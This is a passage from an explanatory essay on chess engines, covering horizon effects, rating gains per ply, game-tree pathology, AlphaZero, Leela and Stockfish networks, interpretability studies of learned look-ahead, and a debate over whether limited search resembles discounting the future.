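Programmers mostly chose uneven depth instead. *Chess AI* (2021) notes that Stockfish 14 cuts short the lines that look bad and searches promising ones beyond its reported depth. There is therefore no single distance at which events drop out of the search. In posts collected on the Chessprogramming wiki, the programmer Amir Ban argued in 1998 that exposure to horizon effects usually limits a program's strength more than its depth does, and that searching everything deeper is a poor cure. Hyatt wrote in 2006 that extensions reduce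 the effect but cannot eliminate it.

### Postponed losses and hurried gains

Somebody who discounts the future has a reason to put off losses and hurry gains, because both matter less the later they come. Programs with a short search also do this. They give up pawns to postpone the loss of a bishop, and they take two points now when they could have eight a few moves later. But the program counts these later events, like the return on a sacrifice, in full within the search depth and not at all beyond it, unless the evaluation detects them. It does not give them less weight for being later.

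Discounting and limited search predict different behaviour. A player that discounts the future benefits from any delay of a loss, and more from a longer one. A program with limited search gets no benefit from a delay that leaves the loss within its search, but if a delay of two plies moves the loss outside, its evaluation improves by the full value of the piece. A single king step can therefore change how the program plays. When White's king was one step away from the knight, the CC Sensory 9 gave up pawns to keep the knight. Friedel explains that if the king had stayed beside the knight, the machine would have found that it was losing the knight anyway, stopped trying to save it, and won the game.

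## How much does searching deeper improve play, and can it make play worse?

A deeper search moves the horizon further away. To measure how much this helps, programmers have let a program play against a copy of itself that searches less deeply. They express the result in Elo points, the rating scale of human chess. A player with a rating advantage of x points should score, on average,

1 / (1 + 10^(−x/400))

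points per game, with one point for a win and half a point for a draw. An advantage of 200 points gives an average of 0.76. Masters have ratings of about 2200, grandmasters need 2500, and a few human players have passed 2800.

### Rating points per ply

In 1982, Ken Thompson published the classic measurement of how search depth affects play, using his chess machine Belle at depths below ten plies. Regan reports in *Rating Computer Science Via Chess* that each extra ply gained Belle about 200 rating points, so a copy of Belle scored about three-quarters of the available points against a copy that searched one ply less. In a follow-up experiment, Thompson and Joe Condon found that the gains shrank beyond a depth of seven plies.

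In 1990, two teams from Carnegie Mellon disagreed about whether the gains from deeper search would continue far enough for a program to beat the world champion. Berliner's team, which had run long series of games between versions of its own program, warned that forecasts of such gains had repeatedly been too high. It concluded that deeper search without more chess knowledge would not produce a world champion in the foreseeable future. Hsu and colleagues predicted that their program would reach a rating of 3400 with a basic search of 14 or 15 plies and extensions beyond 30.

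Regan compares these forecasts with a 1998 chart by the roboticist Hans Moravec. The chart puts Deep Thought II near 2700 at 11 plies, so reaching 3400 at 14 or 15 plies would have required a gain of about 200 points per ply, the rate Belle had gained earlier. Deep Blue searched 13 plies and is rated only 2700 to 2750 on the chart, though it beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Regan concludes that Deep Blue landed between the two forecasts. Ratings from this period are rough because the machines played few serious games against people.

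One reason for diminishing returns is that an extra ply changes the program's choice less often as the search gets deeper. In 2005, experimenters had the program Crafty search 4,500 opening positions to a depth of 18 plies. The chance of finding a new best move fell exponentially with depth. It fell faster in positions closer to the end of the game.

Draws also limit the rating gain. If an engine can draw one game in ten against a perfect player, the perfect player averages 0.95 points per game, a lead of about 510 rating points. If the engine can draw half of its games, the lead is at most about 190 rating points. Regan uses this argument to suggest that chess ratings may have a ceiling not far above today's engines. A program near the ceiling could keep finding better moves and gain hardly any rating points from them, so a small rating gain doesn't mean that searching a ply deeper revealed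 little.

Searching one ply deeper also takes less extra computation than it used to. In a position with 30 to 40 legal moves, an engine that uses only alpha-beta pruning needs about six times as much computation for each further ply as for the one before. Engines now cut unpromising lines short, which has brought that factor below two. But if an engine searches those lines to half the reported depth, it can miss a mate in n plies until the reported depth reaches 2n. Belle's gain of 200 points per ply is therefore a poor guide to how much one more reported ply improves a current engine.

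Chess engines' ratings have kept rising. Regan's *Time and Difficulty* (2024) lists Stockfish 16 at 3544, with its two nearest rivals within 15 points. This is above the 3400 that Hsu and colleagues forecast, though engines now play almost entirely against each other, and their ratings are only loosely tied to the human scale. Better software accounts for much of the rise. In a 2014 experiment that Regan describes, a then-current engine on a smartphone easily beat a ten-year-old engine on hardware fifty times as fast.

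### Moves whose value changes with depth

Ratings average over whole games. To see the effect of depth in a single position, you can record each move's value after searching one ply, two plies, three plies and so on. For a move that captures a poisoned pawn or makes a sound sacrifice, the value changes abruptly at one depth.

Regan gives an example in which a quiescence search may score a drawn position as +6 or +7 for White. White has a queen, bishop and knight against a queen and rook. White can give up the queen for the rook and then win Black's queen with a knight fork, leaving a bishop and knight against a bare king. The search may stop there because Black has no capture and is not in check. But Black has a quiet king move that attacks both the bishop and knight and wins one of them, which draws the game.

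In the shortest version of this line, the king move comes at ply 12. White can insert a series of checks before giving up the queen, which pushes the king move back to ply 28. So a program that searches deep enough to refute the short version can still be misled by a longer one. Regan notes that the values in this position can vary widely with the engine, the search depth, and even the amount of memory available for storing positions already searched.

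Programs find other good moves only when they search deeply. In the late 1970s, Ivan Bratko and Daniel Kopec began work on a test of 24 positions, half tactical and half about the strategy of pawn structure. Human players found between 2 and 21 of the right moves, and stronger players generally found more. Today's engines solve the tactical positions at once, but in the hardest strategic position, Stockfish 8 settled on the right move only at depth 26, which took less than 20 seconds on an eight-year-old computer.

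Human players also fall into traps, and Regan has tried to put a number on how dangerous a position is for them. Let u₁ be the value that a strong engine gives the best move, uᵢ the value of move i, and pᵢ the probability that a player of a certain rating chooses move i. The player's expected loss is

Σ pᵢ (u₁ − uᵢ)

Suppose one tempting move loses three pawns and every other plausible move is as good as the best. Players who choose the tempting move 40 percent of the time lose 1.2 pawns on average, while stronger players who choose it 5 percent of the time lose 0.15.

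Regan's model estimates these probabilities from the player's rating and the engine's values for the moves. If it used only the values from the deepest search, a subtle trap and an obvious blunder that lose the same amount would get the same probability. Their values at smaller depths differ, because the trap scores well until the search is several plies deep, while the blunder scores badly from the start. Tamal Biswas and Regan wrote about measuring depth in *Quantifying Depth and Complexity of Thinking and Knowledge* (2015), which is listed in the Chessprogramming wiki's *Depth*.

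A single mistake is weak evidence of how far ahead a player generally looks. A player who chooses a move that looks best at six plies but loses at ten may not have looked ten plies ahead, or may have seen the final position and misjudged it. People also follow a few lines to very different depths, so the player may have looked further on other lines.

### When two plies are worse than one

In these examples, a deep enough search gets the move right. In some games, however, searching deeper makes the choice of move less reliable, unless the search reaches the end of the game. The computer scientists Dana Nau and Don Beal independently discovered this effect, called game-tree pathology, in the early 1980s. Beal had hoped to prove that minimax reduces the evaluation function's errors, and he called his result "disappointing" (quoted by Sadikov, Bratko and Kononenko).

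*Avoiding game-tree pathology in 2-player adversarial search* (Zuckerman, Wilson and Nau, 2018) uses a small tree to show how searching deeper can make play worse. White can play B or C, and Black has two replies to each. White should play B, because it wins against either reply, while one of the replies to C wins for Black.

The evaluation function gives only two values, a win for White or a win for Black. It is wrong 10 percent of the time, and its errors in different positions are independent. If the program evaluates the positions after B and C directly, it misjudges each with a probability of 10 percent. If it searches one ply further, it misjudges B when either of the two leaf positions is wrong:

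1 − 0.9² = 0.19

It misjudges C only if it gets Black's winning reply wrong and the other reply right:

0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09

When B and C come out equal, the program picks one at random. The last column gives the resulting chance that it plays the right move.

| Search | Error for B | Error for C | Program plays B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ply | 10% | 10% | 90% |
| Two plies | 19% | 9% | 86% |

The estimate for the starting position also gets worse. Direct evaluation is wrong 10 percent of the time. A two-ply search wrongly scores the position as lost for White if the program evaluates B incorrectly and C correctly, which happens with probability 0.19 × 0.91, or 17.29 percent.

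The damage comes from Black choosing the reply with the lowest value, so one leaf position with a wrongly low value is enough to make B look lost. Such an error becomes more likely as the number of replies grows. If Black had 30 losing replies, as in a typical chess position, the chance of at least one such error would be 1 − 0.9³⁰, or 96 percent. Chess programs do not misjudge won positions nearly that often, so their errors cannot follow this model.

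### Pearl's game

*An Investigation of the Causes of Pathology in Games* (Nau, 1982) found the same effect in a complete game with a sensible evaluation function. Judea Pearl had invented the game to study search methods. The board is a grid of squares, each randomly assigned a 1 or a 0. One player cuts the board in half vertically and throws one half away. The other player then does the same horizontally, and they continue until one square is left. If it holds a 1, the player who moved last wins; otherwise the opponent wins.

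Nau's evaluation function counted the ones remaining on the board. He set the proportion of ones at about 38 percent, which gives both players a reasonable chance of winning. He calculated how often a program finds the right move when one of its two moves wins and the other loses. Guessing would be right half the time.

For comparison, he changed only how the board is filled. In the new version, each branch of the game tree is randomly assigned +1 or −1, and a final square holds a 1 if the values along the path to it add up to more than zero. Two positions that share most of their path now tend to have similar values. The table shows the results with 12 moves left to play.

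| Search depth | Right move in Pearl's game | Right move in the version with related positions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 ply | 63.3% | 87.2% |
| 4 plies | 61.1% | 92.0% |
| 6 plies | 60.2% | 94.1% |
| 8 plies | 58.5% | 96.5% |
| 10 plies | 51.7% | 98.0% |
| 11 plies | 100% | 100% |

At ten plies, the program playing Pearl's game does hardly better than a coin toss. At eleven plies it is always right, because with one move left the count of ones determines the winner. In the version with related positions, the program improves at every depth. Nau (1983) describes pathology as affecting a large class of game trees and a wide class of evaluation functions, so it is not limited to counting ones.

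### Why chess mostly escapes

Chess is much closer to Nau's second version. A move usually leaves most of the pieces where they were, so a strong position tends to lead to other strong positions. Sadikov and colleagues credit this explanation to two 1982 articles, one by Beal and one by Bratko and Matjaz Gams.

In the small tree above, suppose the two positions after B are so alike that the evaluation function gets either both right or both wrong. The chance of an error for B is then 10 percent instead of 19, and the program finds the right move 90.5 percent of the time, slightly more often than with a one-ply search. If B had 30 replies this similar, the chance of an error would also be 10 percent, instead of 96.

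An error shared by related positions can also leave the choice of move unharmed. If an evaluation function overrates every leaf position by one pawn, the ranking of the moves doesn't change. According to Zuckerman and colleagues, Sadikov and colleagues observed something like this in the ending of king and rook against king. As the search got deeper, the program chose the right move more often, even though the values that minimax passed back could become less accurate.

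Pearl proposed that early endings protect real games. In chess, some lines end early in mate, and the program can score those positions exactly. In the small tree, if one of Black's two replies to B ended the game, only the other could be scored wrongly. The error for B would again fall to 10 percent, and the program would again be right 90.5 percent of the time.

People have also suggested that deeper search helps because evaluation functions become more accurate towards the end of the game. Nau argued against this as a general explanation. In Pearl's game, a one-ply search finds the right move 59 percent of the time with 15 moves left, 81 percent with six left and 95 percent with three left. Deeper searches therefore used much more accurate evaluations but led to worse choices. He added that chess evaluations of the time were notoriously poor in the endgame, whereas this explanation requires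 them to be good there.

But Lustrek, Gams and Bratko (*Why Minimax Works*, 2005) found that in their model, a lower chance of error at greater depth is enough to remove the pathology, without any further assumption about the tree. Positions in this model have a range of values instead of being just won or lost. A deeper search reaches more extreme positions, where a mistake about who is winning is less likely. An evaluation that is off by one pawn can easily pick the wrong winner in a nearly level position, but not when one side is a queen ahead. The two results are compatible, since an improvement too small to help in Pearl's game may be large enough in another model.

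Five years later, Nau, Luštrek and colleagues (2010), in *When is it better not to look ahead?*, combined these lines of work by testing several causes together. In their artificial game trees, as Zuckerman and colleagues summarise the results, pathology was more likely and more severe when

- each position had more moves,
- the evaluation function had fewer possible values, and
- neighbouring positions had less closely related values.

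Chess has many moves in each position, which counts against it, but its evaluations are fine-grained and its neighbouring positions are usually similar.

Searching deeper can still make play worse in some chess positions. Nau and colleagues also examined chess endgames for which databases give the true result of every position. Deeper search helped overall, but between 5.5 and 9.2 percent of the positions were pathological, meaning that deeper search made play worse there. Zuckerman and colleagues argue that any game both players can win must contain such positions. In a tree with two moves per position, one ply of search increases the error only when the player to move loses whatever they do. It raises a 10 percent error rate to 19 percent, because misjudging either move is enough to misjudge the position. A second ply may reduce the error. If the opponent has two winning replies to each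 losing move, the search misjudges that move only if it misjudges both replies, and the total error drops to about 2 percent.

Kalah was the first real game in which researchers found pathology throughout, although only when players had enough moves to choose from. The researchers used simplified rules that ended each game after a fixed number of moves and left out the extra turns. Their finding is consistent with the story of the high-school kalah program, because a search that reached the opponent's final haul would have counted it exactly. The researchers were instead measuring how often deeper search picks the right move across many positions.

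### Does more computing power make a program more far-sighted?

More computing power lets a program search further ahead, but whether this improves its choices depends on the game and the evaluation function. In Pearl's game, a program would choose better moves by looking only one ply ahead instead of ten. The ten-ply program is more far-sighted in the sense that it counts later events, but less far-sighted in the sense that its choices turn out worse later.

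A program could also use extra computing power to decide when to ignore its deeper search. Zuckerman and colleagues built a method that does this, called error-minimizing minimax. At every position, it compares the likely error of the searched value with that of a direct evaluation and keeps the more reliable value. In the small tree, it would evaluate B directly and search C, which lowers the error for the starting position from 17.29 to 9.1 percent. They also tested it on 5,000 boards of Pearl's game, using an evaluation function that was wrong 20 percent of the time. At a depth of seven plies, it made over 20 percent more correct choices than ordinary minimax.

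The method also beat minimax at simplified kalah at every depth tested. But both programs searched equally deep in these games, which favours the new method. It cannot use ordinary alpha-beta pruning, because it needs the errors of positions that pruning would skip, so minimax could search deeper in the same computing time. The method also assumes that errors are independent, which is least true in games like chess.

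Tyler's claim begins with the observation that programs with few resources are short-sighted. This holds up well for chess, where extra plies have usually made programs stronger, even if each one now adds less than it did for Belle. But the improvement depends on chess positions resembling their neighbours and on evaluation functions being good enough to benefit from the extra depth. In a setting more like Pearl's game, an agent with more computing power could look further ahead and make worse choices. Similar failures can occur outside minimax, when a search samples only some lines and misses a nearby trap, or when an agent plans with an inaccurate model of its surroundings.

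## Can a better evaluation function replace a deeper search?

A program can use extra computing power to judge positions more accurately instead of searching more of them. The Nim machine is the extreme case because its test is exact. Nobody has such a test for chess, where a more accurate evaluation usually takes longer to compute, so the program examines fewer positions in the same time.

To put this cost in plies, let b be the factor by which the computation grows with each further ply. If a new evaluation takes r times as long as the old one, the search loses about

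log r / log b

plies. For an engine that uses only alpha-beta pruning, b is about six, so an evaluation 1,000 times slower costs just under four plies. Engines that cut unpromising lines short have a b of two or less, and for them the same evaluation costs at least ten plies, though each of those plies adds less to their strength.

For decades, programmers kept the evaluation function quick to compute. Shannon's formula involves little more than counting, and his successors added hand-written terms for features such as king safety. Each new term slowed the search, so it had to improve the program's play by more than the slowdown harmed it.

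### AlphaZero

In December 2017, Google's AI laboratory DeepMind announced AlphaZero, a program that made the opposite trade. It learned chess by playing against itself, starting from only the rules. Its neural network outputs a policy, which gives each legal move a probability of being the best choice, and a value, which estimates the result of the game.

AlphaZero searched about 80,000 positions per second, while its opponent Stockfish 8 searched about 70 million. By the formula above, searching 875 times as many positions adds about four plies with plain alpha-beta pruning and almost ten when b is two. AlphaZero still won 28 of their 100 games and drew the rest. Critics objected to Stockfish's settings, including the fixed time of one minute per move. DeepMind then published the results of a longer match under more tournament-like conditions, in which AlphaZero won 155 of 1,000 games and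 lost six.

AlphaZero became famous for long-term sacrifices. It would give up a pawn or a piece to shut an enemy bishop out of play or keep the enemy king exposed, and might not win the material back for dozens of moves. Its training helps explain this. Shannon's formula starts from material, so a programmer has to add a term for everything that might compensate for a lost pawn. AlphaZero's value output was trained on the final results of games, so if the side with fewer pawns usually won a certain kind of position, the network learned to rate that side higher. In the earlier condition for accepting a sacrifice, training raised k, the fraction of the return that the evaluation credits in advance.

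In Flohr's TalkChess discussion *Does bounded rationality allow draw-traps against perfect-play-seeking agents?* (2026), John Kominek describes another long-term plan. AlphaZero, and later other engines with neural networks, would advance a white pawn to h6 and keep it there, close to where Black's king usually stands. Engines with hand-written evaluations could not handle this "thorn pawn" well and eventually made a mistake.

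AlphaZero also searches differently from Stockfish. It uses Monte Carlo tree search, which has no fixed depth and adds one position at a time to the tree. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine that volunteers have built on AlphaZero's design since 2018, uses a variant of it. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, give the rule by which Leela decides where to search next. Starting from the current position, it repeatedly follows the move with the highest

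Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

Here Q is the average value of the positions searched so far after the move, P is the move's policy probability, n counts the visits to the move, N counts the visits to all moves from that position, and c is a number that grows slowly during the search. When the search reaches a new position, the network evaluates it once and the engine averages the result into Q for every move on the path, reversing the sign at each ply. When the search ends, the engine plays the move with the most visits.

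Suppose c is 2 and the engine has visited a quiet move 99 times and a sacrifice once. The quiet move has an average value of 0.1 and a policy probability of 80 percent, so it scores 0.1 + 2 × 0.8 × 10/100, or 0.26. The sacrifice has a value of −0.2 from its one visit. If its policy probability is 10 percent, it scores −0.2 + 2 × 0.1 × 10/2, or 0.8, and the engine searches it next. If its probability is only 2 percent, it scores zero, and the engine doesn't search it again until the position has had about 370 visits. A low policy probability therefore delays the search of a sacrifice but doesn't rule it out.

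### A fast network for Stockfish

In 2019, Leela became the first engine with a neural network to win the final of the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC). Stockfish still used a hand-written evaluation but was improving quickly. According to its release notes, Stockfish 11 was 150 rating points stronger than the version that had lost to AlphaZero.

In August 2020, Stockfish adopted a small neural network called an NNUE, designed to be fast to compute. A chess move changes only a few of the network's inputs. SPEC's benchmark description *706.stockfish_r* explains that the engine updates the network's very large first layer instead of recalculating it, and recomputes only the small layers after it. Low-precision arithmetic saves more time, so the engine can still search many millions of positions per second. The developers removed the hand-written evaluation altogether in Stockfish 16.1,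 released in 2024.

Stockfish 18 can search over 500 million positions per second on the most powerful hardware, according to its notes from early 2026. Stockfish 19, released in September 2026, is up to 44 rating points stronger. Its developers trained its network on hundreds of billions of positions, all of which had been rescored by a strong Leela network, according to the Stockfish 19 notes. Stockfish thus gets some of the benefit of a slow evaluation without computing it during a game, because its fast network has already learned to imitate the slow one.

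The table shows some of the TCEC finals, each of 100 games. Most of the results come from Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal* (2026).

| Season | Stockfish's evaluation | Opponent | Score for Stockfish |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 (2018–19) | Hand-written | Leela | 50.5–49.5 |
| 15 (2019) | Hand-written | Leela | 46.5–53.5 |
| 18 (mid-2020) | Hand-written | Leela | 53.5–46.5 |
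| 19 (late 2020) | Neural network | Leela | 54.5–45.5 |
| 28 (2025) | Neural network | Leela | 57.5–42.5 |
| 29 (early 2026) | Neural network | Reckless | 59–41 |

Stockfish beat Leela in Season 18, shortly before Stockfish got its own neural network. So in mid-2020, a fast search with a hand-written evaluation could still match a slow search with a much better evaluation. Stockfish has won every season since then, and Leela did not reach the 2026 final.

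The size of Stockfish's lead depends partly on the hardware. TCEC provides up to 512 processor threads for Stockfish and eight graphics cards for Leela, according to *Stockfish 18 for STC Rating List*, a 2026 TalkChess thread. The 2025 score corresponds to a lead of about 50 rating points. Under different playing conditions, Stockfish leads by 208 points (3652 to 3444) on an April 2026 rating list quoted in *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026).

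### Playing without a search

Some programs do almost no search. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, with 270 million parameters to predict Stockfish 16's evaluations. The program evaluates the position after each legal move and plays the move with the best result, so strictly speaking it still searches one ply. It reached a blitz rating of 2895 against people on the chess site Lichess.

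*Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) points out that the same program was rated only 2299 in a tournament against engines. Ratings from separate groups of players are hard to compare, but this is almost 600 points below its rating against humans, which is a large gap. Ruoss and colleagues claimed grandmaster-level play only against humans. Their network did not match Stockfish 16, and they could not tell whether a larger one would.

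They also acknowledged that Leela's networks play better without search than theirs do. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) studies one of Leela's networks, BT4, which won all five games against a person rated above 2100 while choosing each move in a single pass. Five games is a small sample, and the opponent may not have been a master. *Beyond Search-Imitation* calls such networks master-level because the evidence for "grandmaster" is too weak.

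The same paper gives two reasons why Leela's usual training does not suit a network that has to play without search. First, the policy learns to predict how often the search visits each move, which is only a rough guide to the move that gives a player without search the best chance of winning. For instance, the search may favor a sacrifice that needs an exact follow-up, even though a network playing without search may miss the follow-up. Second, the training positions come from games between programs that search, and a weaker player without search gets into different positions. The paper addresses this by training the network further on the results of games it plays without search.

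### Look-ahead inside the network

A network that plays without external search may still look ahead internally. It passes the position through a fixed series of layers, and some layers could calculate what follows from a move. In 2024, Erik Jenner and colleagues looked for such calculations in one of Leela's policy networks. That network has 15 layers and keeps a separate set of numbers for each of the 64 squares, so researchers can trace which squares influence the choice of move.

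Sandmann and colleagues describe three tests that Jenner's team ran on puzzles the network solves. In one, the team made a small change to the position, such as removing a piece, and ran the network on both versions. They then copied the numbers for one square at one layer from the changed position into the original. The probability the network gave to the right move fell most when they did this for a few particular squares, including the one the player would move to at ply 3. The network's choice of first move therefore depended on information about its next one.

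The team also found a component in a late layer that carries information from the ply-3 square back to the square of the first move. Blocking this one connection had an unusually large effect on the probability of the right move. Finally, they trained a small classifier (a probe) to predict the player's move at ply 3 from the network's internal numbers. When Sandmann and colleagues repeated this test, the probe was right in up to 90 percent of solved puzzles. A successful probe shows only that the information is present, while the other two tests show that the network uses it.

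Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended the tests to longer lines and found that the network can process information up to seven plies ahead, counting both players' moves. The probe became less accurate with distance, and at ply 7 its accuracy was low, though still higher than on an untrained network. Cruz concludes that ply 7 is near the network's limit.

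Later moves affected the choice more in some types of position than in others, depending, for example, on whether the pieces moved to the same squares and whether mate was near. The network also considered more than one line. In puzzles with an alternative solution, disturbing the squares that mattered for one line often made the network choose the other. But seven plies would not be enough to find a move like Shirov's bishop sacrifice, after which Topalov played on for 13 plies. The network would have to recognise the kind of position or rely on an external search.

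### Solutions that the network finds and drops

Sandmann and colleagues found many cases where a network refused a winning sacrifice for some reason other than failing to look far enough ahead. They studied the same Leela network as Jenner's team and read out a choice of move after each layer by switching off the contributions of all later layers and passing the result to the policy output.

The study tested each layer of the network on 10,000 Lichess puzzles, each with one clearly best line. The full network solved 88.6 percent. In some of the puzzles it failed, an earlier layer had found the solution, but the final output was a different move. The study calls these forgotten puzzles, and 57 percent of them involved a sacrifice, compared with 26 percent of the solved ones. A puzzle counted as a sacrifice if the player's material balance fell below its starting value at some point in the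 solution.

The study's figures imply that about 450 of the 10,000 puzzles were forgotten. The network dropped the solution in about 10 percent of the sacrifice puzzles that at least one layer had solved, compared with about 3 percent for other puzzles. It still solved most of the sacrifice puzzles.

The researchers collected 8,648 forgotten puzzles from the much larger Lichess database. They kept only puzzles that are hard to judge without looking ahead. To make sure the full network could continue the solution once it had begun, they also required it to give each of the player's later moves a probability above 50 percent, given the earlier moves. In this set, 87.3 percent of the solutions involved a sacrifice, and in 68.3 percent of the puzzles the network chose a quiet move instead. Nearly half of the solutions ended in checkmate.

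Jenner's team got similar results on these puzzles. The ply-3 square again had a large effect, and the probe predicted the move at ply 3 with up to 79 percent accuracy. In one mate in two, blocking the single connection between the ply-3 and ply-1 squares cut the probability of the right move from 5.8 to 1.0 percent. The effects were somewhat smaller than in solved puzzles, partly because the right move had a lower probability to begin with.

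In 97.0 percent of the 8,648 puzzles, the value output also rated the position after the right move above the position after the move that the network chose. If the program had used the value output to compare just these two moves, it would have played the right one in those puzzles.

In 63.4 percent of the puzzles, the right move was still on top until the last step of the last layer. To find out what changed there, the researchers took measures of king safety and threats from the hand-written evaluation of Stockfish 8. For each measure, they calculated the average change that a layer's choice of moves would produce:

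Σ π(m) × Δ(m)

where π(m) is the probability that the layer gives move m, and Δ(m) is the change in the measure when a player makes that move. The earlier layers favoured threats against the opponent and attacks on the enemy king. Later layers gave more weight to the safety of their own king and to reducing the opponent's threats.

The researchers tested whether this shift caused the errors. They adjusted the network's internal numbers at the second-to-last layer to reduce the weight given to the opponent's threats. They tuned the adjustment's strength on the 10,000 ordinary puzzles, then applied it to the forgotten puzzles, leaving out the few that appeared in both sets. With the adjustment, the network solved 71.7 percent of these forgotten puzzles. Adjustments in random directions helped much less.

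The adjustment would not necessarily make the network a better player. With it, the network solved 519 ordinary puzzles it had previously failed and failed 129 it had previously solved, but puzzles favour aggressive play because their solutions are often sacrifices or forcing moves. The last layer is very useful in normal games. In a tournament Sandmann and colleagues ran between the layers, the second-last layer was rated 1670 and the full network 2268. Caution is probably right in most positions, but the network is also cautious in some where it shouldn't be. The researchers found forgotten puzzles in four other Leela networks too, but tested the cause in only one, and they do not know how the preference for safe play works inside the network.

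They also checked whether training had taught the network to prefer the wrong moves. When they ran Leela's training search on the forgotten puzzles, it visited the right move most often in 99.4 percent of them. If these positions had come up in training, the network would have learned to play the right move.

Leela soon corrects most of the errors when it uses an external search. The table shows the share of puzzles where Leela played the right first move, using either its normal policy or the policy read from the second-to-last layer.

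| Positions searched | Forgotten puzzles, normal policy | Forgotten puzzles, second-last layer | Solved puzzles, second-last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 43.7% | 76.7% |
| 8 | 53.7% | 75.3% | 98.6% |
| 32 | 78.3% | 86.4% | 99.6% |
| 128 | 92.0% | 94.8% | 99.9% |
| 800 | 97.8% | 98.6% | 99.97% |
| 2,048 | 99.1% | 99.3% | 99.99% |

Searching only eight positions recovers more than half of the forgotten solutions, so even a small search can find solutions that this network does not reliably find alone.

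A program can look ahead and still refuse a winning sacrifice. Leela's network, for example, can calculate the later gain and rate the resulting position higher, yet choose the safe move. This matters for Tyler's claim, because an agent that turns down a later gain may have considered it and rejected it for another reason.

### Fortresses

Fortresses are among the positions that have misled engines most persistently. In a fortress, the weaker side can hold a draw despite being well behind in material, because the stronger side can keep moving its pieces but can't make progress. Searching a few plies deeper doesn't help, since the material is the same at every leaf position. A player can claim a draw after 50 moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move, but that is 100 plies away. Unless the search reaches that far, the evaluation has to recognise the draw.

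In a simple example from Flohr, Black has a king, a bishop and a pawn against a king and a pawn, but White's pawn blocks Black's, and White can draw by keeping the king near the corner. Stockfish 17.1 rated Black a little over half a pawn ahead. The correct score for a draw is zero, but the error is far smaller than the value of an extra bishop. An engine with endgame databases would evaluate the position exactly right, because these cover every position with up to seven pieces.

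According to its release notes, Stockfish 18 evaluates fortresses "significantly better than previous versions", though the notes give no figures. The notes attribute this to improvements in the search, including a method that corrects the evaluation using patterns found during the search. A network can also recognise a fortress without any search. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024) includes a position in which the paper's network found the only move that reaches a fortress and correctly rated the result as a draw.

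Flohr wanted to know whether a person could use such positions to trick an engine into giving up a win. He tried to build one in which the engine had to choose between losing the useless bishop and losing something that looked less valuable but was needed to win. Even at shallow depths, the engine gave up the bishop and found a mate. Another participant, posting as syzygy, was sure Stockfish badly misjudges many positions, but thought a person would need luck to find one and steer a game into it.

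Kominek recalled that in 2000 Robert Hyatt could still list several weaknesses in chess programs that people knew how to exploit, including blocked positions, greed for pawns and slow attacks on the king. Kominek thinks these tricks no longer work for humans. But Stockfish can still use blocked positions against other strong engines. It moves its pieces back and forth until the 50-move limit approaches, and the opponent may then make a mistake in a position that should be a draw.

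The participants did not expect evaluation to replace search completely. Syzygy pointed out that a programmer can always change an evaluation function to get a particular position right, but that no function that fits in all the world's data storage could get every position right. Kominek argued that a modern engine limited to a two-ply search would again make horizon errors that an opponent could exploit, however good its network.

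## Is a short search the same as discounting the future?

Tim Tyler made his claim in the comments under a LessWrong post about careers in research. The discussion had begun with whether an agent should care less about the distant future. Tyler thought most discounting comes from an agent's limits, and he used chess programs as his example. A second commenter thought a rational and moral agent may simply value later things less, and disagreed with almost every step of Tyler's argument.

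### What the two commenters disagreed about

Tyler wrote that when a program prunes its search, it usually gives no value to events beyond the cutoff, because it has not foreseen them. He counted this as a kind of discounting, since the program ignores future rewards, and he expected it to fade as agents gain abilities and resources. He named other limits with a similar effect: agents may die before a reward arrives, they age, and they are bad at predicting and influencing later events.

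The opponent first objected to the choice of example, because only the result counts in chess, so it can't show whether later benefits should count for less. The objection is right about goals, but having only the result count also makes chess a good example for Tyler's purpose. If a program acts impatiently even though its goal contains no impatience, the cause must be its limits. Tyler also argued against building discounting into an agent's values, because the agent would keep discounting after the limits that had justified it were gone.

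The opponent next argued that how much you care about the future is settled before you ask how to act. You can fail to predict next year and still care about it, although someone who doesn't care may not bother to predict it. Caring less about the future is pure time preference, while acting as if you cared less is as-if discounting. A chess program's short-sightedness is as-if discounting.

The opponent also argued that an evaluation should estimate the whole future, including the part the program has not searched. Someone who estimated their lifetime's pleasure by adding up only the next few years would never put up with school for the sake of a higher income later. The opponent compared an evaluation of the whole future with A*, a standard method for finding the shortest route. A* estimates the remaining distance, and as long as it never overestimates, it cannot wrongly discard the best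 route. Tyler replied that an agent's estimates are bad because its resources are limited, and that the same limits prevent it from replacing them with better ones.

Both descriptions partly fit Shannon's formula, since it includes pawn structure but is mostly a material count. The comparison with A* also suggests, though neither commenter pursued this, that a short search can make a program either too cautious or too adventurous about later gains, depending on its evaluation. A material count undervalues sacrifices, but a program whose evaluation overvalues attacks will sacrifice for gains that never arrive, as if it gave the future too much weight.

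The opponent saw the dispute as a choice between 10 utils now and 11 utils in 20 years, where a util is one unit of whatever the agent ultimately values. An agent with a discount rate above about 0.48 percent a year prefers the 10 utils now. More computing power would not change its choice, because it already knows both amounts.

### A go player with an endless future

The opponent proposed an example that requires no search. A man plays go in a coffee shop, gaining one util for each win and losing one for each loss. If he plays slowly, a game takes an hour and he wins 70 percent of the time, which earns him 0.4 utils an hour. If he plays quickly, he wins only 60 percent of his games but fits three into an hour, which earns him 0.6 utils an hour. Over an endless future, both totals are infinite, but he can still compare the hourly rates and choose to play quickly.

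The rates no longer help when a professional offers him lessons. Each week of lessons takes 50 utils and keeps him away from the coffee shop, but turns 1 percent of his losses into wins from then on. Suppose he would otherwise play 150 quick games a week, which earn him 30 utils. The first week of lessons then leaves him 80 utils worse off, but turns 0.6 losses into wins in every later week, a gain of 1.2 utils a week. He recovers the 80 utils in 67 weeks and comes out ahead after that. The same is true of every further week of lessons. With an endless future and no discounting, he should therefore always take another week of lessons, which means he never plays again.

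The opponent pointed out that discounting is the standard way out of such problems, and that a risk of death does the same job. If the player has a 5 percent chance of dying each year, he is alive after t years with probability

0.95^t

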